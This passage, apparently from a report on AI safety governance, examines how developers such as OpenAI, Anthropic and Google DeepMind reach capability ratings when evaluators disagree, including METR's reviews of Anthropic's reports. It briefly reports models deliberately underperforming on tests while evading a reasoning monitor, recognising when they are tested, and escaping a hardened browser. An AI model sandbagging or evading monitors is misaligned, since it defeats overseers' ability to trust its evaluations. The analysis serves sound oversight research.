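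The team should also decide in advance how to combine estimates, because the method can determine the outcome. With a cut-off of 10%, the team would need stronger safeguards if it used the mean of the five earlier estimates (2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 40%), which is 12%, but not if it used their median, which is 5%.

Voting rules have the same effect. If each evaluator votes for safeguards whenever their own estimate is above the cut-off, a majority vote always gives the same decision as the median. Here only the evaluator at 40% would vote for safeguards, so the team would reject them four to one. The table shows how large M must be relative to F for this panel to adopt the safeguards under each rule.

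| Rule | Estimate that decides | Safeguards if M is more than |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator in favour is enough | Highest, 40% | 1.5 times F |
| Mean | 12% | 7.3 times F |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.0% | 13.2 times F |
| Majority, or median | Middle, 5% | 19 times F |
| All five must be in favour | Lowest, 2% | 49 times F |

The mean and the median lead to different decisions only when M is between about 7 and 19 times F. If everyone thinks M is at least 50 times F, the team can adopt the safeguards without arguing about which rule to use.

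When the losses really are at stake, the mean has an advantage over a majority vote. If M is nine times F, the five evaluators' expected losses from going without safeguards average 1.08 × F, which is exactly the loss at their mean estimate of 12%. Their expected losses from adopting the safeguards average less, at 0.88 × F. A majority vote ignores how far each estimate is from the cut-off, so it counts an estimate of 40% the same as one of 11%.

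The company can also run another test before deciding. At 12%, the better of the two immediate decisions has an expected loss of 0.88 × F, so even a perfect test isn't worth running if the combined loss from the test and any delay is greater than that. Switching on the safeguards during the test is often sensible, because the company can remove them later but can't undo an attack or take back a model that people have already downloaded.

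### Votes and vetoes

Suppose five independent evaluators each say only whether the model is dangerous, and each is right 80% of the time. The company could act on one warning, require all five, or choose something in between. If it acts on one warning, it misses a dangerous model only when all five evaluators are wrong, which happens 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). But it raises a false alarm about a safe model whenever at least one evaluator is wrong, which happens 67.2% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

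The last two columns of the table show how dependence changes these figures. They use the earlier example in which all five repeat one person's opinion in half of cases and judge independently in the other half.

| Warnings needed | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, half copied | False alarms, half copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 67.2% | 10.0% | 43.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 26.3% | 10.3% | 23.1% |
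| 3 (majority) | 5.8% | 5.8% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| 4 | 26.3% | 0.7% | 23.1% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 0.03% | 43.6% | 10.0% |

Acting on a single warning only helps if someone on the panel would disagree with the others. It almost eliminates missed dangers when evaluators judge independently. But if they copy one another, the company misses one danger in ten, hardly fewer than under a majority vote, and still has more than three times as many false alarms.

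Even with independent evaluators, a lone warning is weak evidence if the votes are all the company knows. Each warning multiplies the odds of danger by four (0.8/0.2), and each reassurance divides them by four. One warning and four reassurances therefore divide the odds by 64. If the chance of danger was 10% before the vote, it is now about 0.2%, and safeguards are justified only if M is more than 576 times F. With two warnings and three reassurances, M has to be more than 36 times F. If M is nine times F, a majority vote is the best rule for this panel.

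That calculation assumes all warnings are equally informative, which is rarely true. A vote gives one evaluator's vague worry the same weight as another's discovery of a transcript in which the model completes a dangerous task.

"Unanimity" can also mean opposite things. A single evaluator can block the model's release if everyone must agree that it is safe, or block the safeguards if everyone must agree that it is dangerous. A company that promises a unanimous decision should say which rule applies when the evaluators disagree.

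An evaluator with a veto is also likely to face more pressure to stay quiet, because their objection alone would delay a release. Voting at least spreads that pressure across the panel. Managers could also avoid vetoes by appointing people who rarely object.

One accountable decision-maker can read the reasons behind each judgement, give a virologist's view more weight on virology, and answer publicly for the result. But if this person is no more accurate than the evaluators and ignores them, the company misses 20% of real dangers and raises false alarms about 20% of safe models. The company can reduce that risk by attaching a smaller consequence to each warning, such as requiring a written reply after one warning and another test after two. An unnecessary reply takes an hour, so the threshold for requiring one can be very low.

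### Who decides at the developers

OpenAI gives the final decision to one person. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the testing results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or outside testing. It can also seek independent expert opinions. It then makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk.

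OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for one-year terms. It also appoints the chair, who makes "any final decisions needed for the SAG". The leadership can act without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The board is therefore the only body in the framework that can overrule the chief executive.

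OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation. But the framework has no voting rule and doesn't require anyone to record minority views or pass them to the leadership or the board. Suppose three members think a model has reached Critical and four, including the chair, think it hasn't. OpenAI could follow every written step and still send the chief executive a recommendation that doesn't mention the three members' view.

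Employees can also raise concerns about violations of the framework or about how OpenAI implements it. This route suits someone who thinks the company skipped a test better than it suits a team member who accepts that everyone followed the procedure but thinks they reached the wrong answer. When OpenAI announced its first phase of embedded assessments, it did at least list dispute resolution among its protocols for outside assessors.

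The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If they decided to go ahead, they had to share the capability report and any internal and external feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Dissent in that feedback would therefore reach people above the two decision-makers, which OpenAI's framework doesn't ensure. For Claude Opus 4.6, the feedback included a staff survey. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

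Google DeepMind spread the responsibility more widely. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, a model that reached an early-warning level triggered a response plan, which corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council then reviewed and approved. The framework listed several possible bodies, so an evaluator who disagreed couldn't tell from it which one would make the final decision. Neither Google DeepMind's framework nor Anthropic's 2025 policy set out a vote or a separate procedure for recording dissent.

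### The reported break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team

A company can keep the same decision-makers and still change who prepares their evidence. The *Financial Times* described such a change when it reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, a claim the company disputes. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI said in its denial, which also appears in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report.

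The two accounts may describe much the same arrangement. The Next Web points out that people disagree only about whether the team still exists, not about the division of work by subject. It argues that no single team now has a complete view, but also that specialists who work beside the engineers may understand the models better and get their warnings acted on more easily.

Both arguments are reasonable. Specialists inside a product team face the same trade-off as embedded evaluators, and they may also share the team's interest in a release date. Reporting to the head of safety should reduce the second problem. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, not the Preparedness team, has the power to recommend a rating, so even a complete break-up of the Preparedness team wouldn't have changed who formally decides. A break-up would matter more for a risk that involves more than one subject,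 such as a model with strong hacking skills that acts without permission.

### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High as a precaution, and in February 2026 it did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. According to the framework, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached", even without direct evidence. The company also explains that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but can't establish that a model has it.

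This rule helps a divided team because the evaluators who put the risk at 2% and 40% may both agree that nobody has ruled out the danger, even if they never agree on a probability. They can then support the same safeguards for different reasons.

Taken literally, though, the rule would require the strictest safeguards for every model, because nobody can show that the probability is exactly zero. In practice, "rule out" has to mean that the probability is below some small number. If that number is 5%, the company is acting as though M is 19 times F, and if it is 1%, as though M is 99 times F. OpenAI doesn't publish a number. Without one, two evaluators who both estimate 3% could disagree about whether they have ruled out the danger, and they would again be disagreeing about the question.

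GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how many choices the rule involves. Four tests are relevant to whether it reaches High in biology, and OpenAI had set an indicative threshold for each, a score suggesting that the model may have reached that level. Astra sometimes refused to answer, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives scores that count refusals as successes, as a cautious upper bound.

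| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The tacit knowledge test falls below or above its threshold depending on how refusals are treated. OpenAI concluded that Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds and should "precautionarily" count as High, though further laboratory studies of uplift might change that conclusion. Two of the three tests above their thresholds may be too easy for current models, and OpenAI is considering retiring them. Without those two, one test is above its threshold and one is below, so two careful evaluators could easily disagree. The precautionary rule allows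 OpenAI to assign a rating even if that disagreement remains.

OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about the Critical level in biology. It decided that it didn't need to treat Astra as Critical because the model stayed below the indicative thresholds on all four of the newer tests. OpenAI accepted these low scores as enough even though it called the thresholds preliminary. For three of the tests, it said that setting a threshold was difficult and that it had drawn on a survey of 14 outside experts.

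A low score also rules out less risk if the model may have deliberately underperformed. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately failed. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following an instruction, so this isn't evidence that it held back on the biology tests. But because it can underperform and usually avoid detection, its low scores are weaker evidence of safety than those of a model that can't.

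### Astra's move to Critical

The cybersecurity rating changed over 25 days. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and some expert assessments.

OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High straight away after the same kind of finding, but it didn't yet treat Astra as Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary. Under the 2025 framework, if a model is Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead created what was in effect a temporary level between High and Critical. On 7 August, it paused only the internal work on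 Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and began monitoring all agentic use of the model.

That seems a sensible response to a few days of evidence, but the framework doesn't describe such a level. It also says that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and Constantin reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence on Astra as preliminary.

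On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra meets the Critical threshold, and its account of the decision described what further testing had found. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. In one example from the system card, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled from memory.

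OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

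This evidence is much closer to the wording of the threshold than a benchmark score is, but it still leaves some room for judgement. One of the two ways to reach Critical requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the expert-led examples cover a browser and an operating system. An evaluator could accept every result and still question how many systems the threshold requires.

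None of these accounts reports that OpenAI's staff disagreed about Astra. The new evidence is enough to explain the change from "cannot rule out" to "meets", so the change doesn't suggest that they did.

### The case against precautionary ratings

Precautions take up computing power and users' time. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "significant compute cost" for monitoring the public version. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards may wrongly flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may then have to review the action before the model continues, while tasks run through the programming interface stop.

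Some of these downsides also affect safety. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, so other defenders had to wait to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. A company that leaves out these safety effects will underestimate F and set its cut-off too low. Astra's Critical rating wasn't merely precautionary, but the same safeguards would have the same downsides for a model that turned out not to need them.

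People may also start to ignore warnings if they are frequent. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and the company raises an alarm whenever any of its five independent evaluators gives a warning. It will raise an alarm for 71% of models, and only 14% of those models will be dangerous. That is barely higher than the 10% of all models that are dangerous, so staff and customers would be right to pay little attention to the alarm. Under a majority vote, 64% of the models that cause an alarm would be dangerous.

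OpenAI can limit this problem by clearly separating precautionary ratings from confirmed ones, as it did in calling Astra's biology rating precautionary. But a precautionary rating can become permanent. OpenAI first used one in biology in July 2025 and was still using one for Astra more than a year later. Once safeguards are in place, a developer has less reason to pay for the slow laboratory studies that could show whether the model needs those safeguards. Some of OpenAI's benchmarks can no longer help answer that question, because almost every new model scores above their thresholds.

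A critic could also object that "cannot rule out" lets a developer avoid an uncomfortable finding. The safeguards are the same either way, but it is easier to publish that a model might help novices make a weapon than that it does. The developer could answer this objection by giving a probability and the threshold for acting on it, such as "We put the chance at 12%, and we act above 10%." The rating would still be precautionary, but outsiders could challenge either number.

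These objections are strongest when safeguards are burdensome and false alarms are common, but they don't show that a developer should wait for proof. If M is nine times F, the developer should act once the probability exceeds 10%, so it will often act on models that turn out to be safe. The better response is to make the safeguards less burdensome, keep precautionary ratings separate from confirmed ones, and set a review deadline for each precautionary rating.

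### Recording dissent

A record of dissent is only useful if a later reader can tell what the person disagreed about. "Two members expressed reservations" doesn't tell them. Suppose the company used the median of the five estimates, got 5%, and decided against stronger safeguards. The evaluator at 40% could record the following, and the decision-maker would add a reply:

| Entry | Invented example |
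|---|---|
| Estimate, and the panel's | 40%, against a median of 5% |
| Point of disagreement | The testers used weak tools, so the score understates the model's ability |
| Decision this person would make | Stronger safeguards before release |
| What would change their mind | A second team spends two weeks with better tools and gets a similar score |
| Reply from the decision-maker | The testers already tried three sets of tools, with little difference between them |
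| What would change the decision | Anyone raises the score above the expert median |

The entry on what decision the person would make matters because a dissenter may accept the 5% and still want safeguards, for example if they think M is 99 times F.

The evaluator should write the entry before learning whether the model caused any trouble. The company should attach it to the recommendation, so that the chief executive and the board read both together. If dissent goes into a separate file, the people who could act on it may never see it. A junior evaluator who wants to stay anonymous above their own team usually can, because the decision-maker needs to know their evidence and relevant experience more than their name.

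NASA has a more formal system for its space flight projects. Someone who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can ask for a formal review. The two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends. The dispute then goes to the next level of management and can go as high as NASA's Administrator.

A record of people's reasons can show what they disagreed about, which a simple count of votes would hide. In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded that the space shuttle *Discovery* should not fly, because foam could break off its fuel tank and damage the shuttle. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, approved the launch anyway. The two officials didn't appeal, because they thought the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The remaining disagreement was therefore mainly about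 whether to risk losing the shuttle, not about the danger to the astronauts.

*Discovery* returned safely, but that doesn't prove the two officials wrong. Even with a 5% chance of being lost, the shuttle would have returned 95% of the time. Similarly, an AI company that releases a model without incident should be careful about concluding that its dissenters exaggerated the risk.

NASA's system would suit AI developers especially because opponents have to write down the agreed facts together, which makes them find out whether they disagree about the evidence or only about what to do. AI developers would need a faster version, since a review that goes through several levels of management could take longer than the time between model releases. They would also need someone outside the chain of people responsible for the release. At OpenAI, this could be the board's Safety and Security Committee.

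### What should reopen the decision

A small amount of new evidence can reverse a decision when the team's probability is close to the cut-off. If the probability is 5% and the cut-off is 10%, the odds have to rise from 1:19 to 1:9, which would take a result just over twice as likely if the model has crossed the threshold than if it hasn't. If the team used the mean of 12% instead, a result about 1.2 times as likely if the model hasn't crossed would bring the probability below the cut-off. Before deciding, the team can work out which pending results would be strong enough to reverse the decision, and agree to meet again if one arrives.

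OpenAI already has a partial version of this. When it accepts a model's risk, it documents its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that may no longer hold. For models subject to the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI says it will update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the justification. Its examples are further training that changes the model's abilities, new uses that increase the risk, and a serious incident. Every six months, it also considers whether to update its reports on its most capable models.

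The developer may skip the six-monthly update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. These exceptions save work, but they work poorly when the rating is disputed. Someone may have found a better way to use the same abilities, and the older model may remain available after the new one arrives. A dissenter's condition should therefore trigger a review even when one of the exceptions applies.

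Decisions should be open to change in both directions. If an uplift trial finds that novices gain almost nothing, the company should be able to lower a precautionary rating, using the same ratio of M to F that it used to raise it. OpenAI allows itself to weaken safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm the release and the lack of protection, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly, and it must stay more protective than the other developer. This adjustment concerns what safeguards can still achieve, so it shouldn't alter the evaluators' recorded judgement of how dangerous the model is.

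The dissenter should be able to call the review when their recorded condition occurs, without first persuading the majority. This gives them less power than a veto would, because the original decision stands until the team meets again. It also burdens the company much less than a veto and gives evaluators a reason to state precise conditions that others can check.

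## How Anthropic and METR handled their differences over Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic and METR have left an unusually full public record of a disagreement about the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Anthropic's staff first disagreed among themselves about how close the model was to a capability threshold. METR then disagreed with Anthropic about what the staff's answers showed, though both concluded that the risk was very low.

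A model would reach the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Such a model might speed up AI progress so much that existing ways of assessing and reducing risk stopped working. Anthropic had benchmarks for showing that a model was below the threshold, but according to its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the model had roughly reached the scores at which they stopped being useful. In one test, Opus 4.6 made code run 427 times faster, above the test's threshold of 300 times, which Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. It achieved this with experimental software around it and did less than half as well with the standard set-up, so better software might bring out still more ability.

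Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of its staff. The answer mattered less than usual, though, because Anthropic had already met or committed to both requirements for a model at AI R&D-4. Opus 4.6 met the required security standard, and Anthropic had promised to write a report, for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, making the case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. It made that promise so that its compliance wouldn't depend on a subjective rating. Other developers could do the same when evaluators dispute a rating but the safeguard is easy enough to adopt anyway.

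### Sixteen answers and five follow-ups

Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff. Its previous surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time it included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. It also acknowledged the opposite problem, that people who use a model less know less about what it can do.

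The main question was whether Opus 4.6 had a better than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better software and tools around it. The first answers were:

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely with three months of improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Several of the five people who didn't answer "unlikely" had given other answers that seemed to contradict that answer. For example, some thought the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or said it had made them only slightly more productive. Anthropic contacted all five directly and reported that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Its final count was zero out of 16.

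That explanation is plausible. The system card describes a question about researchers in each person's own domain. Someone whose work was easy to automate could therefore have honestly said yes without thinking the model met the full threshold. Staff also described weaknesses in the model that would matter in a real researcher, such as difficulty revising plans after learning new information. Anthropic was right to ask about the odd answers. A similar misunderstanding probably explains the outlying first estimate in the Cybench workshop.

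Anthropic was also open about the split. It published the first answers, called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", and wrote that the margin was unclear. It noted that some respondents thought the model could already do the job with sufficiently powerful tools. The summary in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) is worded more confidently, describing Opus 4.6 as "far from" able to fully automate research and development in key fields. Both statements could be true, because automating whole fields is harder than replacing one junior researcher, but they give very different impressions of how close the model was.

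The final count contained a mistake. The Risk Report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold as defined. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five people had never directly said so. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Even if so, Anthropic should have recorded a missing answer rather than a no, because someone who misread the question hasn't answered it. METR suggested saying that one participant didn't answer directly and that the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

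### Asking only one side again

METR objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

Anthropic followed up only with the five people who had given an answer other than "unlikely". Even without any pressure, this could lower that number but not raise it, because nobody asked the other eleven whether they had misunderstood.

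Suppose one answer in five was a mistake, whichever answer the person gave. If Anthropic had asked all 16 people again, about one of the five would have moved down and about two of the eleven would have moved up, raising the count from five to about six. Following up with only the five would have lowered the count to about four, making the model look less capable when correcting all the mistakes would have made it look more capable.

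Anthropic had a better reason to doubt the five than this example suggests, since several had contradicted themselves. But the "unlikely" answers could be checked too. Staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Someone who reported one of the highest gains but answered "unlikely" would be worth questioning, and Anthropic doesn't report having looked for such people.

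A fairer follow-up would have sent everyone the same clarified question and collected a second private answer, as the IDEA procedure does. The person asking should also have had no responsibility for the release. If all five had still changed their minds and none of the eleven had, Anthropic's conclusion would have been much stronger.

### What zero out of 16 can show

Even if all 16 people had clearly said no, the survey would leave room for some of their colleagues to disagree. Suppose a fraction q of such staff would say yes. If the respondents answer independently, the chance that all 16 say no is (1 − q)¹⁶. This falls to 5% when:

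q = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) = 17%

At the usual 95% confidence level, the survey is compatible with up to about 17% of similar staff saying yes. If the person who never answered directly really meant yes, the limit rises to 26%. If Anthropic had kept the first answers, in which five people did not say "unlikely", the limit would have been 55%. Anthropic would need about 300 people, all saying no, to bring the limit down to 1%.

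These figures are counts of people who would say yes, not estimates of the probability that the model is dangerous. The count would be zero if all 16 believed the model had a 2% chance of reaching the threshold, and also if they all believed it had a 45% chance.

METR considered this one of the survey's significant problems. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the answers to that question alone could not narrow the risk further than 0% to 50%. Under the earlier cut-off rule, a developer that considers a missed danger nine times as bad as unnecessary safeguards should act when the risk reaches 10%, and this survey couldn't show whether its staff's estimates were above or below that level.

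METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. Percentages would be better, because Anthropic could then see how far apart people's estimates were and combine them. They would also make a follow-up more informative, because someone could change their answer from "likely" to "unlikely" by moving only from 60% to 45%.

### Questions that more respondents wouldn't fix

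METR also thought that the survey's wording might have encouraged people to say that the model fell short. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, and its opening described staff's answers as a main input in "ruling out or in" that level. METR didn't think it was inappropriate to mention this purpose. But the table containing the main question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which suggested the answer Anthropic expected.

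METR also doubted that staff could judge the question accurately. Its earlier randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a model estimated the most it could do with better tools.

METR recommended a larger sample and more information about what access each person had to the model and for how long. But a larger sample wouldn't correct for a leading label or an error the staff share.

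Two more of METR's objections would apply even if every staff member had judged the model perfectly. Anthropic argued that a model that can't fully automate AI research poses little risk of this kind. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up progress before it reaches that point. For example, it might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the overall direction. Staff could correctly answer that such a model wouldn't replace a researcher, even though the danger could already be serious.

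Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that models would automate it before, say, dangerous biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing the fields. METR didn't investigate further because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

### How METR graded the disagreements

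METR lists its objections separately and gives each one a grade:

- A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion.
- A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but, in METR's view, doesn't affect the main conclusion.
- A critical issue is likely to affect the main conclusion.

Its review of the Risk Report, as Anthropic originally published it, contained these nine issues:

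| Issue | Grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered everything below 50% | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge AI's effect on their work | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Significant |
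| Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk | Minor |
| The survey's wording may have influenced answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |
| Anthropic left out that the survey asked about "modest" improvements to software | Minor |

The grade for the one-sided follow-up seems too low. The follow-up reduced the count from five to zero, or to one unanswered question, so it changed the survey's result more than anything else did. The grade may be low because METR had access to summaries of the conversations, but those summaries came from Anthropic, whose method was in question.

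METR also gives separate verdicts on the reasoning behind a claim, the information provided, and whether it agrees with the claim. The table shows three of these verdicts, which METR gave on the assumption that Anthropic would supply the missing answer and restore the word "modest".

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, fully automating research and development in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
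| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR accepted Anthropic's starting point and its conclusion, but wasn't sure that the first supported the second. These separate verdicts showed Anthropic what to fix much more clearly than a single overall grade would have. Anthropic could correct its description of the survey by rewriting a sentence, but it would need a new argument to show that partial automation was safe.

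METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but because of evidence that Anthropic hadn't used. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and people had been using the model publicly for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared more information, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR found this information useful rather than sufficient. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original Risk Report.

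METR graded no issue as critical, because a critical issue is one that threatens the conclusion, and METR already had outside evidence for accepting the conclusion. It explained that without this evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers weren't good enough. Someone who reads only that there were no critical issues could easily think that Anthropic had almost proved its case. METR could prevent this by giving two grades, one for the developer's argument alone and another that takes all the evidence into account.

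Some of the outside evidence also came from the model's release. Months of uneventful public use can reassure a reviewer in May, but Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it made its decision in February. A company would never have it for a model used only internally, and automated AI research would probably begin with internal use.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on system cards, had expressed similarly mixed views soon after the release. In his commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, he agreed with Anthropic's choice of safeguards but argued that the company's process was breaking down and might fail for a later model.

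### Nine weeks from evidence to publication

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Anthropic shares a non-public document with a small METR team, which can discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a joint Slack channel |
| 25 March | METR sends Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements |
| 14 April | METR sends a draft of the whole review |
| 27 April | METR sends two finished versions |
| 8 May | METR publishes both |

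METR sent the list of disagreements almost three weeks before the draft review. This gave Anthropic a chance to correct factual errors and supply evidence before METR had written an overall verdict. Conceding a single point is easier for both sides before they have a complete report to defend.

When a developer corrects its report during a review, the report improves, but readers may never find out what was wrong with it. METR also avoided this problem by finishing two versions of its review. The original covered the Risk Report as Anthropic had first published it. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would correct the report by stating that one person had never answered directly and by adding the word "modest". METR removed one significant and one minor issue from the updated version and explained why in an appendix. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the original version, and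 promised a further review if Anthropic's actual changes affected its opinion.

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review. The two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the review for sensitive information before METR could publish it. METR could have told readers about any cuts, but Anthropic made none. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. This was a useful protection because outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

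The veto could still have influenced METR without Anthropic ever using it. A reviewer who knows that the developer can block publication may soften a criticism so that the rest gets published. METR's published criticism was severe, so there is no obvious sign of this. METR wanted future agreements to let developers remove only sensitive details, and Anthropic gave up its veto in the later terms for METR's embedded team.

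### METR's reviews of the sabotage reports

METR had first tried this kind of review in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report, Anthropic's internal review of it, and some of the underlying data. It also interviewed key employees and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence it depended on. When it reviewed the staff survey, by contrast, METR had to rely on Anthropic's summaries of what the five people had said.

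Anthropic and METR settled many of their differences before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, while the published version listed 9 and 3. Some of the remaining issues were new, so the drop doesn't show exactly how many were resolved. Anthropic had also redacted from its own report its reasons for thinking that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. METR recommended including at least a summary, and the published report gave some details.

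Readers of that review could see how many issues had gone but not what most of them were. METR was more open in its next sabotage review, which covered Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed both the report Anthropic published on 11 February and a revised version METR received on 3 March, and it published both reviews. It later did the same for the automated research report.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusions in both cases while disagreeing with parts of the argument:

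| Report | METR's main disagreement | METR's conclusion on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1 | The models might reason towards harmful actions without writing the reasoning down | Very low |
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's tests might miss bad behaviour, partly because the model may recognise that it is being tested | Very low but not negligible |

METR had seen minor examples of bad behaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. As with automated research, METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if people hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

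In the October review, METR also asked Anthropic to spell out which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which errors would change Anthropic's conclusion. An evaluation team should ask the same of a dissenter. The same request would have helped with the staff survey, because Anthropic had not set in advance how many yes answers would count as crossing the threshold. It expected a model at AI R&D-4 to receive "many affirmative responses" across most or all areas of work, which left it unclear whether five out of 16 would have been enough.

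### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Reviewers who have little contact with the developer have to handle differences in another way. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed it, each working about one day a week for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

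To keep their judgements independent, the reviewers each read the safety case alone and listed concerns before the group began its structured analysis. Later, two of them checked the logic of every step, each taking one branch of the argument, and then criticised each other's work. They attached each doubt to the step it affected, so readers could see which part of the argument was in question. METR's itemised list is useful in a similar way, although Barrett and colleagues had no comparable exchange with the developer to clear up misunderstandings.

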